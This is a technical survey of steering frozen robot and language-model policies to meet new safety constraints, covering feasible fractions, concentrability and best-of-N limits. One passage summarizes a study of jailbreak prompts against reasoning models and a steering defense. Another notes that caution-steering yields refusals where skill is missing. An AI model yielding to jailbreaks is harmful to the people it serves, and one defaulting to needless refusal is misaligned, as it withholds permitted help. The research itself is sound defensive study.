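# Limits of steering a trained model to meet new safety constraints

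## Frozen models, new constraints and the meaning of a repertoire

Steering a trained model means changing its behavior while it runs, without updating its weights. Operators of robots and language models use it when a safety requirement arrives after training, such as a new keep-out area on a factory floor or a new rule about what a chatbot may tell people. The trained model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each action or response in each situation, and it is frozen if its weights don't change. Engineers can steer a frozen policy in many ways, but how well any of them works depends largely on how often the policy already produces the newly required behavior.

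Suppose a robot arm learned to move objects across an empty table from demonstrations that all followed roughly the same path. After deployment, somebody puts a rack across that path, and the arm must not touch the rack. The arm's joints can reach a detour, but none of the demonstrations took it.

In *DetAug*, O'Mahoney, Zoellner and Havoutis (2026) trained policies on obstacle-free demonstrations of a pick-and-place task, then tested them on real hardware with cups, a tube, a jar or a rack in the workspace, always leaving a feasible path. Two methods that steer a frozen policy succeeded in 35% and 30% of 40 trials each. A policy trained on the same demonstrations with random detours added succeeded in 87.5%, though its training data contained no obstacles either. In simulation, the steered policies avoided obstacles fairly well but often failed to finish the task. One avoided the obstacle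 in 74.7% of episodes but completed the task in only 36.0%, and many of its episodes ran out of time. On hardware, the steering corrections also disturbed the grasp, so the lack of detours in the original demonstrations does not explain the whole gap there.

In *Certify, Then Select*, Moroncelli and Roveda (2026) trained a simulated wheeled robot on demonstrations that passed a central obstacle on either side, so its policy learned both routes. They then blocked one side with a keep-out zone, but the frozen policy could still produce the other route. With their best steering method, which used the policy's own samples to look several decisions ahead, the robot reached the goal without entering the zone in 99% of episodes.

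### Why operators leave the weights alone

The obvious way to add a missing detour is to train the policy on detours, but often nobody can do this or wants to pay for it. O'Mahoney and colleagues note that training a robot model with billions of parameters is too expensive for many users and can take days. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (Hossain, Basher and colleagues, 2026) adds two more obstacles. Access to the training data may be restricted, as is normal for anyone who received only the finished model. In some cases, any change to an approved policy also means approving it again.

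Regulation illustrates that last reason. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act, says that a high-risk system counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment after a change that may affect whether it complies with the Act. For medical devices in the United States, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes plans through which manufacturers can get specified changes authorized in advance. Such a plan is unlikely to cover changes made to meet a constraint nobody foresaw. Freezing the weights may not avoid the need for a new assessment, because the European wording covers changes to the system as a whole, and adding a steering layer may count as one.

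### Five operations

*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) groups the methods for frozen robot policies into gradient updates, reweighting or resampling, selection among candidates, and explicit constraints such as projection. Sorting methods by what they change is more useful for understanding what a frozen model can still produce. If we include changes to the prompt and the network's internals, this gives five operations.

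Selection changes only which sample the system uses. The operator draws several samples from the frozen policy, checks them, and keeps one that passes. In best-of-N, the most common form, the system returns the highest-scoring of N samples. Many robot policies turn random noise into an action. With these policies, the operator can also search for a noise input whose output meets the constraint, as Chen, Ruan and Kingston (2026) do in *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering*. The search optimizes the noise instead of relying on random draws, but the result is still an output of the unmodified policy.

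Reweighting changes the probabilities themselves. It multiplies each one by a factor and rescales the result so that everything sums to one:

π′(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · w(a, s)

Here π is the frozen policy, a an action or response, s the situation and w the factor. A common choice is w = exp(r), where r is a reward or a negative cost. *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also considers raising the model's probabilities to a power and multiplying them by those of a second model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes how the operator of a language model can apply the factor token by token, by adding a score to the log-probability of each possible next token. *BayesFP* (Sirigiri, Zhi and Ramos, 2026) applies the factor to whole robot trajectories, with costs that become known only at run time. Gradient guidance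 has a similar aim and pushes a half-generated trajectory down the slope of a cost. Sirigiri and colleagues object that it is a heuristic and does not sample from any well-defined distribution.

Hossain and colleagues point out a limit of multiplying the frozen policy by a second policy that encodes the new goal. When the set of actions is finite, an action that the frozen policy never takes keeps probability zero, however strongly the second policy favors it, because zero times any finite number is zero.

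Changing the prompt does not have this limit. The same weights define a different distribution over responses for every input, so a response with negligible probability under the old prompt can be the most likely one under the new prompt.

Steering can also change a model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) describes early versions of this method, in which researchers took the difference between a model's activations under opposing prompts and added it back in during generation. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) reports that, in a small gridworld with two routes to the goal, an activation change raised the probability of the upper route from 0.43 to 0.82. But *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) finds that vectors added just before a language model's output layer can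 reach only a restricted family of distributions, which generally doesn't include the ideal reweighted distribution.

The remaining operation is editing the output from outside. A safety filter takes the action that the policy proposes and alters it, usually as little as possible, until it meets the constraint. The result can be an action that the policy would never have produced. Moroncelli and Roveda prove that when a filter projects actions onto the boundary of the allowed set, its output lies, with positive probability, in a region to which the policy gives probability zero. However, a large edit can leave the robot in a state that its training data did not include. The edit may also come from a learned model. *Proxy Policy Steering* (2026) adds a correction to a frozen robot policy and reports that average success on eight real-world tasks rose from 5% to 55%, with gains on six tasks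 where the frozen policy had scored 0%. A good part of the new skill is presumably in the correction rather than in the frozen policy.

### The feasible fraction and availability

For selection, the easiest operation to analyze, one number matters most. Let β, the feasible fraction, be the probability that one sample from the frozen policy satisfies the constraint in a given situation. A single sample then fails with probability 1 − β. If the samples are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − β)^N. The probability that the batch contains at least one feasible sample, its availability, is therefore

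1 − (1 − β)^N

With N = 100 samples, availability is about 63% at β = 0.01 and about 9.5% at β = 0.001. At β = 0, it is zero for every N. Reaching 95% availability takes roughly 3/β samples (299 at β = 0.01 and 2,995 at β = 0.001).

Because β is defined for each situation, averaging it across situations can be very misleading. Suppose β averages 0.5 across all the situations the system meets. If it is 0.5 in every situation, ten samples give an availability of 99.9%. If it is 1 in half of the situations and 0 in the other half, average availability is 50% whether the system draws ten samples or ten million. Availability also only puts a feasible sample in the batch, and something still has to recognize that sample.

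### Three meanings of "outside the repertoire"

When steering fails to produce a required behavior, people may say that the behavior is outside the model's repertoire. That description covers at least three situations, which have different remedies.

If the behavior has zero probability, selection and reweighting are useless at any budget. This can happen when a text generator blocks certain tokens outright, but such clear cases are rarer than one might expect. The last layer of a language model normally gives every token in the vocabulary some positive probability, and a robot policy that transforms Gaussian noise smoothly into actions gives almost every action some probability density. For models like these, a theorem about strictly impossible actions excludes very little, and what matters is how small β gets. Hossain and colleagues' frozen policy for a maze task solved no episodes, and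 every rule for combining it with a second policy also solved none. The policy was Gaussian, so every action had nonzero density, but it had no usable chance of stringing together the right actions for a whole maze.

Or the behavior may be possible but too rare for the budget. At β = 0.001, a system that draws 100 samples will usually come up empty and one that draws 5,000 will almost always succeed. Whether 5,000 is acceptable depends on the clock. Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, tried optimizing the noise input of a frozen robot policy at every decision. Success on a set of hard simulated tasks rose from 4.6% to 15.6%, and the time per decision rose from 0.15 to 9.82 seconds. (Offline reinforcement learning, which studies learning from a fixed dataset, has a related measure of rarity, the concentrability coefficient, for how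 thinly the data cover what a good policy does.)

The last possibility is that the behavior is rare in this context but common in another. Gökmen and colleagues isolated this case in a two-dimensional example. They trained a policy only on demonstrations of reaching for the nearer of two objects, then instructed it to reach for the farther one. The policy had often reached to the same location in scenes where the nearer object was there. Drawing 1,024 samples and keeping the best succeeded in 3.0% of 300 calls. If β was the same in every call, it was about 0.00003. Adding learned directions to the policy's internal computation succeeded in 88.0% after two optimization steps. On a real robot arm, the same method raised the score from 32% to 79%.

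Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report a language-model counterpart in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*. Under jailbreak prompts, which aim to get harmful answers out of a model, they sampled up to 20 candidates for the next reasoning step and kept the safest. Its score stayed below their safety threshold. When they inserted the phrase "Wait, think safely" into the model's reasoning, two candidates were enough to cross the threshold. They conclude that safe continuations exist but have vanishing probability under the attack. Twenty samples are too few to establish "vanishing", since most batches of that size would contain no safe candidate even if the probability β were one or two percent. But the recovery does show that the weights still held the safe behavior, which is what matters for choosing a remedy.

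A claim that something is outside a model's repertoire is incomplete unless it specifies a form of access and a budget. In one simulated scene, Gökmen and colleagues instructed a frozen policy to pick up a particular pack of butter. It took a different object under all 32 noise seeds, but with the learned directions added, it took the right butter under 26 of the 32. Picking up that butter is therefore outside the repertoire for an operator who can only draw samples and is limited to 32, but inside it for one who can write to the activations. The second operator also needs existing demonstrations, from which the directions were learned, and a source outside the policy for the butter's position.

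### Constraints that inaction can satisfy

A system can meet some constraints by doing nothing. A wheeled robot that brakes to a halt will not enter a static keep-out zone, and a chatbot that declines every question discloses no secrets. In Moroncelli and Roveda's wheeled-robot experiment, an ordinary safety filter kept the robot out of the keep-out zone in every episode, but the robot stopped short of its goal in about 20% of them.

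Other systems cannot safely do nothing. A flying quadrotor needs a continuous stream of well-chosen thrust commands. When a filter edited those commands to respect a no-fly zone, the quadrotor stayed out of the zone but crashed in 56% of episodes. A humanoid under a limit on motor effort shows the problem more clearly, because switching off its motors would satisfy the limit but make it fall. When the filter scaled down the torques, the humanoid fell in 74% of episodes.

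This affects what β should count. The probability that a sample obeys the rule can be close to one even when the probability that it both obeys the rule and completes the task is close to zero. An operator who measures only the first will be too optimistic wherever the task matters. Results on language-model safety need careful interpretation for this reason, since a refusal would pass the jailbreak test of Ghosal and colleagues, and most deployed chatbots can refuse. Answering a difficult medical question correctly, with the right warnings for a particular patient, takes skill. If the frozen model lacks that skill, steering it toward caution will produce refusals.

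### One response or a whole course of behavior

A constraint may apply to each action separately, as a keep-out zone does, or to everything the system does over an episode, as a cap on average effort does. Under such a cap, the same strong push may be allowed early on and forbidden later, because the effort still available depends on how much the robot has already used.

When complete episodes are sampled, availability falls sharply with episode length. Suppose each of 50 successive actions has a 0.9 chance of being feasible, given that the earlier ones were. A complete unsteered episode is then feasible with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, and drawing eight complete episodes gives an availability of only 4%. If eight samples are drawn at every step instead, an empty batch is very unlikely anywhere in the episode. Step-by-step selection therefore requires far less sampling for the same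 availability, provided that someone can check the constraint on partial behavior and that the per-step chance β stays at 0.9.

The second proviso often fails because each action determines where the policy samples next. Moroncelli and Roveda found states in front of the blocked route where the wheeled robot's policy still produced actions that passed the safety check, but those actions led to places where it would soon produce none. They therefore estimate viability, the probability that the frozen policy will keep producing feasible actions over the next several decisions. When they added this estimate to their selection rule, the share of episodes in which the robot stalled fell from about 15% to 0.4%.

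## What offline reinforcement learning says about constraints the data did not anticipate

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect as much reward as it can over a series of decisions. Usually the learner can try a policy, see what happens and try another. In offline reinforcement learning, as Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, the learner has only a log of what an earlier policy did and cannot try new ones.

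Steering a frozen policy is similar to offline reinforcement learning, where the data is fixed. The old behavior can't be changed, and a new requirement may call for actions that the policy rarely takes. Theorists of offline reinforcement learning have worked out how much this kind of gap limits performance, and in some cases they have proved that no method can avoid the limit.

### Constrained decision problems

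The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state s, the policy picks an action a, and the environment pays a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A discount factor γ, slightly below one, gives later rewards less weight. A constrained Markov decision process adds safety signals, each with a threshold. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, write the problem as

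maximize J₀(π) subject to (1 − γ) J_i(π) ≥ τ_i for every constraint i

Here J₀(π) is the expected discounted reward of policy π, J_i(π) is the expected discounted total of the i-th safety signal, and τ_i is its threshold. The factor 1 − γ turns a total into an average per step. If the signal is 1 when a robot is outside a keep-out zone and 0 when it is inside, a threshold of 0.99 requires the robot to spend at least 99% of its discounted time outside.

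How a policy scores on all of these depends only on its occupancy, which is how often it visits each state and takes each action there:

μ^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P^π(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The reward and safety functions are known in this setup, and the learner uses the log to learn how the environment responds to actions. An engineer can therefore apply a new rule to old data by marking which recorded positions fall inside the new zone. The policy that produced the log need not have obeyed the rule, as Hong, Li and Tewari (2023) note in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. But the log does not show the results of actions that policy never took.

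### The concentrability coefficient

To measure this gap, theorists compare the occupancy of a policy with the distribution of the data, μ_D. The concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

C^π = max over (s, a) of μ^π(s, a) / μ_D(s, a)

If a policy spends 20% of its time on a state-action pair that makes up 2% of the data, its coefficient is at least 10. If it ever visits a pair that is absent from the data, the coefficient is infinite.

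The ratio matters because a learner's estimates are accurate where it has data. Suppose the squared error of those estimates averages e over the log. A policy with coefficient C visits no state-action pair more than C times as often as that pair appears in the log, so the average squared error over the pairs the policy visits is at most C times e.

The idea goes back to Munos's *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration* (2003). Earlier error bounds for approximate policy iteration, a method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, depended on the largest error anywhere in the state space. Common function approximators such as linear regression minimize the average squared error, which doesn't control the largest one. Munos derived bounds from average errors instead, so they depend on how the states are weighted. *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value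 Iteration*, by Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, later replaced the largest ratio with the average of the squared ratio, which a single rare state affects less.

Chen and Jiang (2019), who credit Munos with the original definition, use a strict version in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*. Their C must bound the ratio for every policy, good or bad. Under suitable assumptions about the learner's value functions (its estimates of future reward), a number of samples proportional to C is then enough. They also proved that learning can be infeasible without such a bound, even if the learner chooses its own data distribution. Their example is a tree of decisions in which every leaf gives a reward half the time, except one that gives it slightly more often. With two actions and 20 levels, the tree has about a million leaves, and the learner has to search them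 all.

Requiring the data to cover every policy is demanding. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives the example of a choice between two arms of a slot machine, where the data mostly show the good arm. Learning to pull the good arm should be easy, but the strict coefficient is huge because some policy could pull the bad arm, which the data rarely show.

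In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) base their theory on single-policy concentrability, a coefficient C* defined for the optimal policy alone. C* equals 1 when the data come from the optimal policy and grows as the data differ more from what that policy would produce. The optimal policy is the comparator here, meaning the well-performing policy against which the theory measures a learner's result.

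### What a finite coefficient guarantees

For a single decision with N samples, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that when C* is at least 2, no method can guarantee an error smaller than about

min(1, √(C*/N))

on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. They also give a method that comes within a logarithmic factor of this. It scores each action by its average recorded reward minus a penalty that shrinks as the action appears more often, then picks the highest score. Researchers call this pessimism. Without the penalty, a bad action that somebody tried once, with a lucky result, can beat a good action with thousands of records.

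When C* is below 2, the optimal action makes up more than half of the data, so the learner can do better with the even simpler method of copying the most common action. The error then falls exponentially with N, but this method fails completely when C* is above 2.

For problems with many steps and S states, their pessimistic method has an error of at most about √(S·C*/N), times a factor that depends on γ. The dependence on S is a problem when the states are camera images or passages of text, because there are practically unlimited numbers of them. The learner must then generalize between states, and a finite coefficient alone no longer guarantees much. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) construct problems in which C* is at most 2 and the learner knows that the true value function is one of four candidates,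 yet may still need a number of samples that grows with the square root of the number of states. The first action leads to one of very many intermediate states, which belong to two hidden groups with different consequences. Because the log consists of separate transitions, the learner can connect the first action to its consequences only if the same intermediate state appears twice.

If the data cover the features of states instead of the states themselves, the number of samples needed can still grow exponentially with the number of steps. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline reinforcement learning theory, describes a lower bound of order (d/2)^H samples for data that cover all d feature dimensions over H steps.

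If the coefficient is infinite, there may be nothing to learn from. Suppose that a log contains only trips along route A, and that route B is either quick and safe or ends at a collapsed bridge. The log looks the same in both cases, so every learner gets at least one of them wrong, and more trips along A would not help. Steier (2025) concludes in the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that consistent improvement is impossible in such cases without further assumptions. One such assumption would be that a map of route B is reliable.

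### Closing the usual route

A new constraint can make a log far less useful, even if every record in it is still correct, because it changes the comparator, the policy the learner has to match. The comparator is now the best policy that meets the constraint, and the old data may contain little information about that policy.

Suppose a delivery firm has logged 10,000 trips, 99.9% of them along route A and 0.1% along route B. Route A is faster, so the best unconstrained policy always takes it, and the coefficient is 1/0.999, or about 1. Then the city bans delivery vans from route A. The best permitted policy now always takes route B, and the coefficient is 1/0.001, or 1,000. If the log contained no trips along route B, the coefficient would be infinite.

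Softer rules fall in between. If the city only caps the share of trips along A, the best permitted policy mixes the two routes, and the coefficient depends on the share of trips it sends along B.

| Rule | Best permitted policy | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always A | about 1 |
| At most 90% of trips on A | 90% A, 10% B | 100 |
| At most 50% of trips on A | 50% A, 50% B | 500 |
| A closed | Always B | 1,000 |
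| A closed, no B in the log | Always B | infinite |

With 10,000 trips and a coefficient of 1,000, the formula √(C*/N) gives an error of about 0.32. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take around ten million trips, ignoring constants. In effect, the firm has ten relevant trips instead of 10,000. The ban also changes which methods work. Before the ban, the firm could train a good policy by copying its drivers, but a policy that copies their most common choice now sends every van down a forbidden road.

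The example is a little too simple, because if A and B are the only routes, closing A leaves B regardless of the data. The coefficient matters when we still need to learn something about B, such as which of its junctions are dangerous or whether it is better than a third route that is just as rare in the data. After a ban, the data may contain few examples of any remaining option, and learners without a pessimistic penalty are then most likely to overestimate an option that did well by chance.

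In the delivery example, the older, stricter coefficient was already 1,000 before the ban, because some policy could always have taken B. Single-policy concentrability requires less data because it assumes that the comparator is known in advance. For someone who expects new constraints but can't say which, coverage of many policies, which the older coefficient measures, is closer to what they need.

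The ban has not made the roads any harder to learn. A firm that could collect new data would send half of its vans along each route and get a coefficient of 2 for either one, but an offline learner has only its existing log. Xie and colleagues define coverability as the lowest coefficient that any data distribution could achieve across all policies. They show that, under a standard assumption about value functions, a learner that is free to explore can learn efficiently whenever coverability is small.

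### Learning a constrained policy from partial data

Even if the data cover the best permitted policy, an algorithm still has to find it. The usual approach is a primal-dual method, which sets a penalty for violating each constraint. It improves the policy under the current penalties, checks how well the new policy meets the constraints, raises the penalty for any constraint the policy violates, and repeats.

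On its way to an answer, the algorithm must check many intermediate policies against the constraint, and some of them will do things that the data never show. It might briefly favor a third route, absent from the log, because an estimate based on no data happens to look good. To set the next penalty, it must know how badly that policy violates the constraint, and the log doesn't contain that information. In unconstrained problems, pessimistic methods handle such policies by giving them low scores, but here a deliberately low estimate could distort the penalties, which depend on the actual size of the violation. Ko and colleagues point out that the method therefore needs wide coverage again. Hong and colleagues' earlier algorithm assumed such coverage, in the form of a bounded ratio for every candidate policy.

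The way around this is to stop evaluating policies one by one and search over occupancies instead. Rewards and safety signals are both sums weighted by occupancy, so the problem becomes a linear program, in which the objective and all the constraints are linear:

maximize Σ μ(s, a) r₀(s, a) subject to Σ μ(s, a) r_i(s, a) ≥ τ_i for every i

Further linear equations ensure that some policy could produce μ by requiring the time spent in each state to match the flow into it. The algorithm then writes μ as w · μ_D, where w is the ratio of the candidate occupancy to that of the data, so any sum over μ becomes a weighted average over the log. Because the algorithm limits w to a fixed maximum, it needs no estimates of what happens in states and actions that the data don't cover.

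Recovering a policy from μ is still difficult. Dividing μ(s, a) by the total for state s would work, but it requires knowing μ_D exactly. A common substitute is to imitate the logged actions, weighted by w. Ko and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions in which this returns a suboptimal policy with constant probability, even though the weights are good. Their algorithm, PDOCRL, avoids this step by treating the policy as a separate variable from the start. It works with partial coverage, as did an earlier constrained method for environments with a linear structure (*A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*, 2024).

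With n samples, PDOCRL returns a policy whose reward falls short of the best permitted policy's by at most ε_n and which misses each threshold by at most ε_n, with high probability, where

ε_n ≈ C* · √(log(size of the function classes) / n)

C* now stands for a known upper bound on the coefficient of the best permitted policy. Because C* is outside the square root, raising it from 1 to 1,000 multiplies the number of samples needed under this formula for the same guarantee by a million. The formula gives an upper bound, so the true requirement may well be smaller.

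The other assumptions are that the learner's function classes contain the correct ratio w for the best permitted policy and the correct value functions for every candidate policy. The learner therefore no longer needs data with wide coverage, but it must still be able to represent the value of policies it has no data about.

Some policy must also meet every constraint with room to spare, which is known as Slater's condition. An absolute prohibition violates it. If the safety signal is 1 in every permitted step and the threshold is also 1, no policy can exceed the threshold. Ko and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold slightly, but in this case that would allow rare violations. Hong and colleagues get exact compliance by aiming for a stricter threshold than the required one, but no threshold is stricter than an absolute prohibition.

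Ko and colleagues tested PDOCRL on eight simulated control tasks. Of the eight methods compared, only PDOCRL kept its average cost within the limit on every task. It also had the lowest average reward, 0.30 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.52 for a method that simply imitates the safe trajectories. On the two tasks with a four-legged robot, its cost was 0.00 and its reward was 0.03 and 0.00, as one would expect if the robot hardly moved. The benchmark's data came from policies that other researchers had trained to be safe under various cost limits. The experiment therefore tests whether the algorithm works when the data anticipated the constraint, and provides little evidence about how it handles unanticipated ones.

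### Single steps and whole trajectories

So far the coefficient has compared single states and actions. One can also compare complete trajectories, as Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) do in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*:

C_traj = max over trajectories of (probability under π) / (probability under the data policy)

This is never smaller than the state-action coefficient, and the gap can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

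In a simple example, a policy passes through five rooms in a row. Each room has a safe door and an unsafe door, and both lead to the same next room. The old policy took the safe door 10% of the time in each room, but a new rule requires the safe door everywhere. Every run visits every room, so the state-action coefficient is 1/0.1, or 10. The old policy took all five safe doors in only 0.1⁵ of its runs, so the trajectory coefficient is 1/0.1⁵, or 100,000.

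A log of 1,000 runs would contain about 100 examples of the safe door in each room, but almost certainly no run that is safe throughout. A learner that works with single steps can combine safe steps from different runs, while one that looks for a complete safe run to copy will find none.

The same arithmetic applies to selection from a frozen policy. An operator who samples complete runs needs about 300,000 for a 95% chance of getting a safe one. If the operator instead samples choices at each door and keeps a safe one, the same chance takes 44 samples per room, or 220 in total.

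Often people have labeled only complete episodes, not single steps. Jia and colleagues show that a learner can still fit scores for single steps to the episode totals, provided each total is a sum over steps, such as a count of unsafe doors. The learner's error in predicting the total for a new policy then depends on the state-action coefficient and the number of steps, not on the much larger trajectory coefficient.

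All of this depends on both doors leading to the same room. If the unsafe door leads out of the building, only one run in 10,000 reaches the fifth room, and only one in 100,000 takes the safe door there. The state-action coefficient is then 100,000 as well. Language models are in this situation if the state is the entire text so far, because two texts that differ in one word never become the same text. Step-by-step selection can still be efficient for them, but only if the model behaves sensibly after beginnings that it rarely produced. We can't determine from the coefficient of its training data whether it does.

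### How far a frozen policy resembles a dataset

If a frozen policy reproduced its training data exactly, the two theories would nearly coincide. In the delivery example, the feasible fraction β would be 0.001 once A is closed, and the coefficient is 1/β, or 1,000. For language models, theorists use a related average, the coverage coefficient, discussed in the next section. Real policies differ from their data in ways that can help or hurt.

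The most obvious difference between a dataset and a policy is that the policy can be sampled again. The log will always hold only ten trips along B, while a policy with β = 0.001 will propose B about 100 times in 100,000 samples. A large finite coefficient therefore means missing information in a dataset, but mostly means more computation for a policy. However, the log records what happened after each action, while a sample from a policy is only a proposal. A hundred proposals to take route B give the operator no information about the bridge. The operator needs another source for that, such as a simulator or a reliable safety check.

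A policy may also generalize, and sometimes the right action is one that its training data does not include for that situation. Gökmen and colleagues steered a policy toward the farther of two objects, although its data did not cover that behavior.

But training can also remove behaviors. A policy that always takes the most common action never takes route B, although the log contains ten examples of it. Trimming unlikely outputs has the same effect. Many language-model operators sample only from the most likely tokens that together make up, say, 99% of the probability, so a token with a probability of 0.1% is never sampled if another has the remaining 99.9%.

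Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) study a related loss in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*. Behavioral cloning trains a policy to imitate demonstrations. In its simplest form, the policy takes each action as often as the demonstrator did in the recorded data. If the demonstrator takes route B on 0.1% of trips, there is about a 37% chance that 1,000 recorded trips will not include it, in which case the clone will never take it. They prove that with too few demonstrations, in some problems, the clone will lack actions it needs to match the demonstrator at least half of the time. They also show that a learner that sees only the clone's runs cannot find out which action is missing, however many runs it sees.

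Adding random actions to the clone restores some chance of taking any action, but the noise has to be very small to preserve performance. In their analysis, with noise that small, the number of samples needed to find a missing action grows almost in proportion to the number of demonstrations.

One proposal is to add variety only where the demonstrations leave doubt. If a state has A possible actions and an action appears k times in n demonstrations of that state, the rule gives that action probability (k + 1)/(n + A). With two possible routes, if all 1,000 demonstrated trips took the first, the second would get probability 1/1,002. After only ten such trips, it would get 1/12. The final policy mixes a little of the policy this rule defines into the ordinary clone, and provably keeps the clone's performance guarantee.

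The difference appears when someone later selects among the policy's outputs. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained robot policies both ways, ran each one 1,000 times in simulation to train a scoring function, and then used that function for best-of-N selection. On a lifting task, the success rate was 59.4% with the ordinary clone and 74.2% with their method. On a harder task, fitting a square nut onto a peg, the rates were 44.8% and 52.4%. On a third task, moving a can, adding noise of a fixed size did slightly better than their method.

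## What theory says about selecting and reweighting a model's outputs

In Wagenmaker and colleagues' experiments, best-of-N selection usually worked better on policies whose training had preserved more variety. The amount of variety left in a frozen policy limits what selection and reweighting can do, and theorists have worked out some of these limits exactly. Most of their results concern a single response y to a fixed prompt, which the frozen policy produces with probability π(y).

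### What selection and reweighting cannot add

Neither selection nor reweighting can produce a response y if the model gives it probability π(y) = 0. When π(y) is positive, the chance that y appears in a batch of N samples is at most N · π(y), so no selection rule can return it more often than that. For example, if a response has a probability of one in a million, best-of-100 returns it with a probability of at most one in 10,000. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove this cap for best-of-N in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* and build much of their analysis on it.

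*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) weights each output y of a frozen policy by exp(r(y)/α), where r is a reward and a smaller α puts more emphasis on it. The resulting policy has the best possible trade-off between high reward and staying close to the frozen policy.

Exponential weights can raise a rare response's probability beyond the N-fold cap, but sampling from the reweighted distribution may still take a very large number of draws. Suppose the required response has a probability of one in a million and a weight a million times that of any other response. Reweighting raises its probability to about one half. The simplest exact way to sample from the reweighted distribution is rejection sampling, which draws from the frozen policy and accepts each draw with a probability proportional to its weight. It would always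 accept the required response and would accept any other response one time in a million. On average, about two draws per million would be accepted, so each output would take about 500,000 draws. Best-of-N would need about 690,000 samples to return the required response half of the time.

Reweighting can be much cheaper if the operator does it token by token. For a pass/fail constraint, Bayes' rule gives the ideal probabilities:

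π(next token | text so far, feasible) = π(next token | text so far) · β(text with the token) / β(text so far)

Here β(text) is the chance that the frozen policy, continuing from that text, will produce a feasible response. It is close to the viability that Moroncelli and Roveda estimated for robots. An operator who knew β for every partial text could generate a feasible response without discarding any attempts. In practice, the operator has to estimate it. Madhow and colleagues do so for general rewards by generating complete outputs from the frozen policy and recording their scores. In one test with a language model and a fixed prompt, their method matched best-of-N with 20–40% fewer queries. However, if none of the recorded outputs is feasible, they provide little information for estimating β.

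### The price of a constraint

How much does a constraint cost if the frozen policy satisfies it only a fraction β of the time? The obvious comparator is the frozen policy conditioned on feasibility. It keeps the feasible responses in their old proportions and drops the rest:

π*(y) = π(y)/β if y is feasible, and 0 otherwise

The coverage coefficient C averages the ratio π*(y)/π(y) over the comparator's responses. Every one of those responses has the same ratio, 1/β, so

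C = Σ π*(y) · π*(y)/π(y) = 1/β

Relative entropy, or KL divergence, is another common measure of the distance between two distributions. It averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so

KL = Σ π*(y) · log(π*(y)/π(y)) = log(1/β)

At β = 0.01, the coverage coefficient is 100 and the relative entropy is about 4.6. The coefficient is also the average number of draws needed to get a feasible response.

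No other policy that always obeys the constraint does better on either measure, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for C and Jensen's inequality for KL. Allowing some violations doesn't help much. A policy that violates the constraint 10% of the time still has a coefficient of at least 0.9²/β + 0.1²/(1 − β), which is about 81 at β = 0.01.

The coefficient rises if the comparator must meet requirements beyond the safety constraint. If only one feasible response in ten also does the task well, a comparator that gives only those responses has a coefficient of 1,000.

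### When the score is imperfect

The results so far assume that the operator can recognize a feasible response. Huang and colleagues study the case where the operator has only a proxy, a learned score that approximates true quality. In their setting, called sample-and-evaluate, an algorithm draws N responses from the frozen policy and sees each one's proxy score and its probability under the policy. It must then produce one response whose true quality is as high as possible, without ever seeing that quality.

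They measure the proxy's error by ε², the average squared difference between proxy score and true quality over the frozen policy's own responses. The shortfall is the comparator's average true quality minus the algorithm's. They prove that for every algorithm of this kind, and every C from 16 up to the largest value the frozen policy allows, there is a problem with coverage coefficient at most C where the shortfall is at least

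¼ · √(C · ε²)

With C = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is ¼ · √(100 · 0.01) = 0.25. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the algorithm loses a quarter of the scale no matter how many samples it draws.

Suppose, for example, that the frozen policy's responses fall into 100 groups, each with a total probability of 1%. Responses in one group have a true quality of 1, and all others have a quality of 0. The proxy scores every response 0, so it is wrong only on the good group, and its average squared error is just 0.01 (ε = 0.1). A comparator that always answers from the good group has C = 100 and a quality of 1. An algorithm that uses only the proxy can't identify the good group, and for at least one choice of that group its quality is at most 0.01.

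The bound is a worst case over problems. The proof fixes the algorithm first and then picks the true quality that hurts it most, so we can't conclude that any particular deployment will lose a quarter of the scale. For one math problem that Huang and colleagues examined in detail, the best of their four scoring models gave its highest scores only to correct answers. More samples could then only help. And if a program can check the constraint exactly, as with a keep-out zone on a reliable map, ε is zero for that constraint and the cost is only computation. (Learned safety checks are proxies too, and the next section covers their errors.)

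### Why more samples first help and then hurt

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove that once N is somewhat larger than C, the shortfall is at most about

R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

where R is the largest possible reward.

The part with N in the denominator is the cost of not having found a good response. It shrinks as the batch grows.

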